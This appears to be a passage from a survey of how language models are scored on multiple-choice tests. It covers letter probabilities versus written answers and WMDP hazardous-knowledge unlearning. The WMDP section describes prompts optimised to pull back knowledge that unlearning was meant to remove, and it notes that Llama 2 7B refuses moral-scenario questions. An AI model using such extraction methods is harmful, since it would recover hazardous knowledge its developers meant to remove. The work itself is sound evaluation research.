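A written reply can begin in many ways, and each beginning may lead to a different answer. The probability that a model ends up choosing C is

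P(C) = Σ P(opening) × P(C | opening),

where the sum runs over all possible openings. A stem replaces the whole sum with one term, P(C | stem). The two probabilities are close if most openings lead to the same answer, or if the model would have begun with something like the stem anyway.

Gemma 2 9B is a case of the second kind. It always started with "The", beginning phrases such as "The correct answer is". The stem supplies similar words and moves the scored position to where the letter would have appeared, so most of the model's gain probably reflects an answer it already had.

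Llama 2 7B's refusals are the opposite case. A stem may well produce a letter for each question on moral scenarios, but the model refuses when a user asks the same questions. The letter may still help estimate what the model knows, though it doesn't show how the model responds to users.

A stem also prevents the model from working through a problem before it answers. Cappelletti and colleagues compared accuracy after a stem with accuracy in free replies, which Llama 3.1 70B matched to the options. Accuracy was similar on most benchmarks, but free replies were noticeably more accurate on MathQA, a set of math word problems, and on ARC Challenge. The researchers think these tests require more reasoning.

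That explanation is plausible for MathQA but doubtful for ARC Challenge, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.2% with the stem. Hanna and Feng got 77.2% from the same model with written answers and no reasoning, so something else in the set-up may have lowered the stemmed scores. The comparison also covers only accuracy, and two methods with equal accuracy can disagree on many questions. Comparing stemmed letters with free replies question by question would better show whether stems change answers.

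### When the model answers a different question

The probability score and the written answer can disagree almost completely when a prompt contains two questions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a short note about a passage and quoted a multiple-choice question on that passage. The quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scoring program compared the probabilities of those five numbers.

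The models often answered the quoted question first. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the researchers let the model write freely, it wrote "A" and then, on the next line, its forecast of "50", which came just after the position the program was reading.

To confirm the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction. For three Qwen3 models, this reduced the share of questions on which an answer letter was the most likely token from at least 95% to zero.

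Rescaling had hidden the fault because the five numbers still gave a forecast for every question. The researchers scored the forecasts by their AUC, the chance that a question the reader got right has a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the three Qwen3 models averaged 0.493.

One check, which doesn't use the answer key, adds up the probabilities of the options' first tokens for each question and flags the prompt if the median sum is below 0.5. All nine models tested on this prompt failed this check. Adding the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" brought all nine above the threshold and raised the Qwen3 models' average AUC to 0.615.

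The repaired forecasts were still weak, with an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 0.5 every time. But two alternatives did worse. Putting markers around the quoted question and asking the model not to answer it left 43 of 64 questions below the threshold for Qwen3 4B, compared with two for the stem. The numbers the models eventually wrote were also less informative than the probabilities read with the stem, with an AUC 0.077 lower on average across the Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B. These written forecasts hardly varied, and Qwen3 14B gave 70 for 232 of 240 passages.

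Option mass alone can miss some faults, so Guo and colleagues recommend several other checks:

- look at the most likely token in the whole vocabulary;
- read what the model writes when nothing restricts it;
- make sure that every option begins with a different token in the actual prompt;
- look for a missing space or line break at the end of the prompt.

The last check matters because the chat templates for the tested Mistral and Falcon models leave out the final space. As a result, the most likely token was often a space rather than one of the permitted numbers.

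### The same fault in testing software

A similar fault affects lm-polygraph, a program for estimating how confident a model is. One of its methods gives the model a question and a proposed answer to judge as "(A) True" or "(B) False", then reads the probability of the token "True". Guo and colleagues ran it on 500 MMLU questions with Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B. The most likely token was an answer letter from A to D on 387, 496 and 500 questions respectively. Many of these letters were C or D, which aren't options in the true-or-false question. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.503 across the three models.

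OpenCompass, the testing program mentioned earlier, has a related problem when one model marks another's answers. In 27 of its 131 configurations for judge models, the prompt quotes a lettered question, and the program reads the first A in the judge's reply as "correct" and the first B as "incorrect". If the judge answers the question instead of marking the other model's answer, the program can record that reply as a verdict. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the researchers found only 23 wrong verdicts in 1,000 and attribute about 19 of them to this confusion. The program accepted all of these replies as valid verdicts.

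### Why low option mass doesn't settle the matter

Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position in lm-polygraph raised the average AUC on MMLU from 0.503 to 0.660, although the two words had a median option mass of at most about 10⁻¹⁰. Adding a stem and reading the labels A and B gave 0.632, so moving to a position with high option mass brought no further gain. If M is the option mass and R is the rescaled probability of "True", then

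P(True) = M × R.

For Qwen3 4B, M tended to be smaller when the model's answer was correct. R distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.674, but M varied so much that it outweighed R in their product, and the program's raw score had an AUC of only 0.423.

Answer letters can keep their ranking at very low probabilities too. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B wrote its answer letter without a leading space, but the program looked up letters with one. The letters with a space had a median option mass below 10⁻¹¹. The most probable letter was still the same with or without the space on 96% of 240 questions, and accuracy was 69.6% with the space, compared with 72.1% without it.

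In the forecasting task, by contrast, rescaled probabilities with a similarly tiny option mass were worthless. Guo and colleagues therefore treat low option mass as a warning, not proof that a score is useless. A tester has to compare the score with whatever it is supposed to predict. High option mass doesn't prove a score is useful either. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the Qwen3 models' median option mass above 0.9998, but the forecasts still ranked the questions less well than forecasts made after the stem.

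### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model uses its first token to start its reasoning, so an answer letter is almost never likely there. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, could not get a complete set of letter probabilities from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on any of 425 prompts. Guo and colleagues had the same trouble with lm-polygraph, which limited Qwen3 8B and 14B to very short answers. With reasoning switched on, both models returned only the marker that opens the reasoning on all 500 questions.

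A tester can get around this by inserting an empty reasoning block and reading the next token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) uses this method to predict from the first token whether a reply will be boilerplate. On a multiple-choice test, the method would measure the model's answers without reasoning, which can be much less accurate than its answers in normal use.

A reasoning model's final answer may not exist when the reasoning starts. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained a classifier to predict a reasoning model's final letter from its hidden states on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the classifier was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter, a difference that could be due to chance. At the end of the reasoning, it was right 91.5% of the time. The result comes from one model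 with 7 billion parameters, and a different classifier might find the answer sooner. Still, the result suggests that one forward pass before the reasoning would often fail to predict the letter the model eventually gives.

Letter scoring still works if the tester lets the model finish its reasoning, adds a stem such as "Final answer:", and then compares the probabilities of the letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee forced a final letter in this way to recover the answers from replies that their marking program had misread. Generating the reasoning first uses up most of the computation that letter scoring would otherwise save.

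### The move to written answers

Testers also turned to written answers because some services, such as the one for Anthropic's Claude 3, did not return token probabilities. For this reason, Mai and Liang used only generated letters for HELM's 2024 MMLU leaderboard, although HELM originally supported both methods. Claude 3 replied in full sentences despite being shown five examples with single-letter answers, so they had to add an instruction to answer with one letter. HELM's scores were often close to those reported by the models' developers, but differed by up to five points.

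Marcuzzo and colleagues ran into the same limits in 2025. They could read option probabilities from Llama 3.3 and, for only the 20 most likely tokens, from GPT-4o. They could not read them from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the reasoning models they tested.

Developers' reports from 2026 include both approaches. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, uses a second model to judge written replies and supports this choice with a comparison against 1,200 human judgements. *Think Twice* gives three MMLU scores for base models: without examples, with five examples, and in a cloze version that scores answer texts. One model gets 48.0% in the cloze version and 74.6% in the ordinary version without examples. The separate cloze score suggests that the other two scores come from lettered options.

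### Errors in reading the reply

Scoring the written answer removes the mismatch between the letter and the reply, but the tester then has to find the answer in the text. Most programs start with regular expressions, which are search patterns for phrases such as "the answer is C". *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often such patterns found no answer. The table gives some of these failure rates in percent.

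| Model | ARC Challenge | MMLU | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 36.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8.1 | 21.8 | 32.4 | 47.4 |

Failures were more common on the harder tests, and larger models didn't always do better. These failure rates can distort a comparison as badly as misalignment does.

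Testers also disagree about how to score a reply that has no readable answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) marks it wrong, while *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends it to a judge model and leaves it out of the score if the judge can't determine the answer. The choice hardly matters at a failure rate of 1.5%, which the first paper reports for 345,600 replies, but Llama 3 3B gave no readable answer in 47.4% of its replies on MMLU-Pro. If 40% of its readable answers were right, it would score 40% with the unreadable replies excluded and 21% with them marked wrong.

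A program can also extract the wrong letter without reporting a failure. Rastogi found that in 17.1% of the replies he could check, an early version of his program returned an option the model had just rejected. In one reply, the model chose E and then explained why it had ruled out A, and the program recorded A. With the uncorrected program, six of the study's comparisons would have been statistically significant instead of four.

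A judge model can handle more varied replies, but it also makes mistakes. *Disentangling* first used one for MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. Human checkers found that the judge accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers switched to matching the extracted letter exactly. Wang and colleagues add that a commercial judge is expensive in large tests and makes results harder to reproduce.

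Programs that combine patterns and judges may give different results because they differ in which method takes priority. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs both on every reply and uses the judge's letter when they disagree. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses the judge only where the patterns fail, and records which method produced each verdict, so a reader can recalculate the score under the stricter rule.

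### Token budgets

Written answers take many more forward passes than letter scoring. If replies average 1,000 tokens, MMLU's 14,079 test questions require about 14 million passes instead of 14,079. Each pass after the first processes only one new token, so the difference in computation is less than a thousandfold, but still large.

Testers limit the length of replies to control costs, and the limit can affect the score. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, a limit of 32 tokens probably cut off a reasoning model before it could answer. Failures can still occur when the limit is generous. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 replies to mathematics problems by hand and found that its program failed on 1.3% of them. In about half of the failures, the model had given several contradictory answers. In nearly a third, the answer was buried in thousands of tokens. The rest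 were faulty outputs, such as one character repeated endlessly.

The paper excludes these replies from accuracy on the grounds that the model is at fault, not the program. That reasoning could equally support marking them wrong, since a user who receives three contradictory answers hasn't received a correct one.

### Where letter scoring remains in use

Letter scoring is still the more practical method for base models, which may never choose an option in free text. It also suits developers who test many versions of a model during training, once the model can connect letters with options. Researchers who study calibration, selection bias and the inner workings of models also rely on it, because a written letter doesn't show how probable the other options were. Ok and colleagues, for example, needed the probabilities of all the letters under every rotation to compare corrections on 41 models.

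For instruction-tuned models, a tester can keep scoring by letter probability, which takes less compute, and check the scores against written answers on a sample. Written answers to 400 randomly chosen questions are enough to estimate a mismatch rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. If the rate is much higher, the tester can try a stem and measure the mismatch again before deciding whether to generate answers for the whole test.

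## Effects on safety tests and opinion surveys

Researchers also use letter scores to judge whether a model knows hazardous facts, prefers true statements to false ones, or leans towards particular opinions. A low score is desirable on a test of hazardous knowledge, so a fault that lowers scores can make a model seem safer than it is. Opinion surveys have no answer key to check the letters against.

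### Hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous but not hazardous itself.

The benchmark's main use is to test unlearning, which is further training meant to remove some knowledge from a model and leave the rest. The paper's own method, now known as RMU, pushes the model's hidden states in a chosen direction when the model processes hazardous text and keeps its behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

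WMDP testers normally use an MMLU-style prompt with no solved examples and take the most probable letter as the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows the usual interpretation, in which lower WMDP accuracy means more successful forgetting, 25% is chance level, and a steady MMLU score shows that the model has kept its general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still compared methods this way in November 2026. It reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores for its own method than for RMU.

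Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That holds only if the model can still express what it knows by letter. For Zephyr 7B, an open model, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, according to figures cited by Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. The earlier formula for symbol binding, accuracy = bk + (1 − b)/4, allows two explanations:

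- The model now identifies the right option on only 29.9% of questions (k = 0.299) and still connects options with letters (b = 1).
- The model knows as much as before (k = 0.644) but connects options with letters on only 12% of questions (b = 0.12).

The MMLU score doesn't show which explanation is right. It shows that the model can use answer letters on ordinary questions, but RMU disturbs the hidden states mainly on hazardous text, so the model might lose that ability only there.

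### Lost knowledge or lost letters

One check is whether the model still answers with a letter. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) counted how often the most likely next token on the biology questions was A, B, C or D. With RMU this happened on only 40% of questions, and accuracy on those was about 40%, well above chance. With another method, ELM, it happened on 90%, and accuracy was still only about 30%. Part of RMU's low score therefore seems to come from a failure to produce letters, which can't be the main cause of ELM's low score. RMU's accuracy figure should be read with caution, because the questions that still got a letter may be the ones that unlearning affected least. RMU also lowered accuracy on a short version of MMLU, which suggests some general damage.

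Feng and colleagues separated the ranking of the letters from their option mass. They compared Zephyr 7B with two unlearned versions, one made with RMU and one with NPO, which trains a model to make unwanted text less probable. For 100 questions from each part of WMDP, they measured how much text they had to add to the prompt before the model answered correctly, and counted short additions as successes. The table compares the unlearned models' success rates with the original model's under three definitions of a correct answer.

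| Definition of a correct answer | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter beats the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Correct letter beats every token in the vocabulary | Much lower | Much lower |
| Model writes out the correct option's text | Lower on biology and cybersecurity | Usually higher |

Unlearning had made the models unlikely to reply with a letter, but it had changed the ranking of the four letters far less. A tester who rescales the letter probabilities would miss most of the drop in those probabilities. But the researchers optimised the added text for each question, so these results describe what someone could get out of the models with effort, which may differ from their ordinary behaviour.

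When Feng and colleagues trained the unlearned models a little further, accuracy on the biology questions returned to roughly its original level when scored by letter, but recovered less when scored by answer text, especially for NPO. A tester would conclude from the letter scores alone that the models had kept the knowledge all along, but might conclude from the answer-text scores alone that most of it was gone. Letter scores can also exaggerate what a model knows. With one adversarial prompt, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model wrote its answer freely. The researchers advise publishing results for several answer formats side by side.

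*Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions and scored each option by the probability of its text. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose each option.

| Option chosen | Original model | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.2 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| B | 19.6 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 23.3 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| D | 21.5 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
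| E (don't know) | 12.4 | 62.5 | 94.2 |

The ordinary four-option test forces these models to pick an answer when they would mostly avoid doing so. An ignorant model should choose "don't know", but a model that has learned to avoid the topic would choose it too. *Leak@k* treats the NPO result as effective removal, yet it also found that the NPO model often wrote gibberish in reply to WMDP questions. A model that writes gibberish would score badly even if it still had the knowledge.

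Reordering the options can help distinguish a model that is stuck on one letter from one that has lost the facts but can still use letters. The latter may keep choosing the same wrong option even when that option's letter changes.

Some studies now run several of these checks together. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed hazardous text from the training data instead of unlearning it afterwards. It reports biology results in both multiple-choice and cloze versions, alongside MMLU and three other general tests. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, measured accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and the probability the model assigned to correct written answers. Their method greatly lowered both and hardly affected results on general computing, which is a more demanding control than MMLU as a whole because it shares so much vocabulary with cybersecurity.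 But both measures would also fall if the model had only stopped expressing the knowledge, which matters here because the method works by changing how the model interprets a request.

The type of question also affects results outside WMDP. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearning caused more errors on true/false questions than on multiple-choice ones. Error rates fell sharply when the researchers used questions that unlearning had not covered, which suggests that the models had learned to fail on particular wordings.

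### Whether 25% is the right target

Even a perfect unlearning method might not bring WMDP scores down to chance (25%). The benchmark comes with a collection of texts to unlearn, which assumes that models learned the tested facts from those texts. *SHRED* (2026) searched the collection for long keywords from each correct answer. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences. The search would have missed paraphrases and short words. Still, a method that made a model forget exactly these texts could leave its cybersecurity score well above chance, and a method that reaches 25% may have damaged something else.

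A model can also guess some answers. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attempt to restore the removed knowledge. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose again, compared with 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, the difference could be chance, but 52% is about twice what random placement would give.

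### Truthfulness and social bias

In their November 2026 study of compressed small models, Abbas and colleagues used letter and answer-text scoring to check whether quantization changes truthfulness and social bias. They tested eight models on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and BBQ, with a thousand ARC Easy questions as a control. BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups. Often the passage doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown".

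In the released versions of TruthfulQA and HaluEval, the correct answer always comes first. When scored by letter on HaluEval, SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, got 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the two options reversed. Scoring by answer text gave 47.6%, about chance. TinyLlama chose the second option more often, so it got 18.8% in the released order and 80.2% in reverse. A tester who used only the released order would have concluded that SmolLM2-135M was almost perfectly truthful and TinyLlama was badly misled, although neither could do much better than guess.

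The scoring rule also affected results on BBQ, a test of social bias. Llama 3.2 1B answered "unknown" to 0.6% of the ambiguous questions when scored by answer text and 47.8% when scored by letter. On ARC Easy, the letter format worked for only some of the eight models. Four did better by letter than by answer text, while three fell to chance.

Compressing the eight models by rounding their weights to four bits significantly changed how often each chose the first option. Five chose it more often and three less often. In a test where the first option is always correct, such a change looks like a gain or loss of truthfulness.

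Several conclusions depended on the scoring rule:

- On TruthfulQA, letter scoring found a significant effect of compression in 10 of 32 comparisons, and answer-text scoring found none in 48.
- On HaluEval, six models changed significantly at four bits under the average log-probability per token. None of the six effects held under both of the other answer-text rules, and three reversed under letter scoring in at least one order.
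- On BBQ, the only significant change under the average per token was a 2.7-point gain for SmolLM2-360M on the ambiguous questions. No other rule confirmed it.

Only one of the ten significant changes under the per-token average remained significant under both other answer-text rules, and it was a loss on ARC Easy, the control. The evidence that compression affects truthfulness or social bias in these models is therefore weak, whichever scoring method a tester uses.

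Even with the letter scores averaged over all rotations, the two methods' estimates of the effect of compression had a correlation of only 0.13, so position preference can't explain the whole disagreement. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring small models by answer text and reporting the results under more than one length correction. They tested no larger models, and a model that uses letters well may not have the same problem.

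### Letter probabilities as opinions

A test usually requires only the most probable answer letter, but an opinion survey uses how the probability is spread across the letters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using OpinionQA's 1,498 survey questions. They read the probability of each answer letter, set aside the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They treated a result of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B like a population in which 60% of people choose A.

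They then compared this distribution with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Many of the questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For N options,

alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1),

averaged over the questions. A perfect match scores 1. On this measure, the models matched the US public about as poorly as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

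Commercial services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so some answer letters may be missing. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter the probability left over or the smallest probability returned, whichever was lower. Suppose a service returns five tokens: A (0.60), B (0.25), "The" (0.06), C (0.04) and "I" (0.02). The remaining probability is 0.03 and the smallest returned is 0.02, so D gets 0.02. That is the most D could have, since a more likely token would have been returned. The rule therefore tends to overstate the probability of rare answers, though only slightly when the answer letters have most of the probability.

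Scoring answer letters from a list of the most probable tokens fails when none of the letters is on the list. All the letters then get the same value, and after rescaling the model appears to have perfectly balanced opinions. A list of 20 tokens makes this less likely than a list of five, but instructing the model to answer with one letter helps more.

### Why surveys are more exposed than accuracy

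A modest preference for the letter A often leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which letter has the highest probability. An opinion survey uses all the probabilities, so the same preference can distort its results. Suppose a model with no letter preference would give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10. Adding 1 to A's logit would leave B as the most likely answer but raise A's probability from 0.20 to about 0.40.

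| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the preference | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With one logit added to A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

B is still the most probable letter, so an accuracy score wouldn't change. But the share of A has doubled, and if A stands for "a great deal", the model now seems to hold much stronger views. Its alignment with a group whose answers match the first row falls from 1 to 0.91. Santurkar and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 between the best- and worst-matched political groups for OpenAI's base model ada, with moderates at 0.822 and the very liberal at 0.791. A letter preference shifts the model's match with every group, often in the same direction, so it may not change the order of the groups. But it can easily distort a comparison between two models with different letter preferences.

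Opinion surveys also have no answer key, so a model that always answers A appears to hold whatever opinions are listed under A. On a balanced test with four options, the same model would score about 25%, and the tester would know something was wrong.

### What remains after randomising the order

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, income and health insurance, and the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

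Researchers measured models' preference for A by asking each question with its options in different orders, averaging the probability of A, and subtracting 1/k, the probability A would have if all k options were equally likely. Every model substantially preferred A. The preference was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose A almost regardless of the question, and instruction tuning didn't remove it. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

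The researchers then averaged each option's probability over the orders. On every question, base models of all sizes gave the options almost equal average probabilities. Census answers vary far more from question to question. About half of respondents are female, for example, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

Averaging over option orders can give every option the same probability even if the model doesn't consider them equally likely. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 in both orders of a two-option question. Each option is labeled A in one order and B in the other, so each averages (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The equal averages show only that the content of the options had no effect on the answer.

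Instruction-tuned models spread their answers less evenly across the options, but the results were not consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly helped only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This suggests another explanation for the earlier findings about opinions. A model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on OpinionQA's surveys and on international ones. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, the groups whose answers are closest to even. The models poorly matched people over 65 and widowed people, who give some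 of the least even answers.

Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held with other prompts and other option orders. This is compatible with the findings of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who saw the link with evenly divided groups both before and after averaging. A ranking of groups can therefore stay the same when the options are reordered and still be weak evidence about the model. Many differences between models, however, disappeared after averaging.

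The census questions are a harsh test because the prompt doesn't describe the person answering. An even split is reasonable when the question is a stranger's sex, but not when it is whether they recently gave birth. The opinion surveys are a fairer test, and the pattern held there for most models. Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions before averaging, so the conclusion may not extend to much stronger models.

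### The defence and the 2026 replies

The main practical argument for letter probabilities is that they take less computation than sampling replies. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), Jian, Mou and colleagues simulated the answers of 2,420 population groups in 59 countries to 160 questions from the World Values Survey. That required about 387,000 prompts for each model. Sampling 100 replies to each prompt would have meant generating about 39 million replies per model.

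Jian and colleagues tested the shortcut on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing the letter probabilities with the shares of each letter in 100 sampled replies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.980, and the lowest for any model was 0.960. This is good evidence that the probabilities can replace repeated sampling in their set-up. But the prompt contained three solved examples and asked for a single letter, so the replies were sampled from nearly the same probabilities they were compared with. The comparison can't detect a preference for the letter A, because it would affect both measures equally, and it can't show what the models would say in their own words. The researchers limit their claim to surveys with fixed options.

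Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, argue for comparing models with each other instead of using absolute scores. They gave 20 models scenarios with two acceptable choices and measured how often each model chose the option that stood for a particular value. The models' ranking stayed largely the same across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, while their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A statement such as "this model is more traditional than that one" may therefore be safer than "this model is 70% traditional". However, a stable ranking doesn't prove that the models have stable values, because if each model has its own fixed preference for the first or second option, and the tester never swaps the two, that preference will also produce the same ranking every time.

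The same paper reviews disagreements about the multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that forced choices hide differences between models once a tester corrects for answer order, and Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural differences without fixed options. Moore and colleagues, however, found that models were fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open questions. Shen and colleagues tested ten models on the World Values Survey and found selection bias under every scoring method, but judged the probability of the full answer text the most reliable.

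Even with the letters corrected, a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match its other behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison of models' answers to a values questionnaire with the values in their free-text responses to concrete situations. Across 14 cases, the median rank correlation within a model was 0.04.
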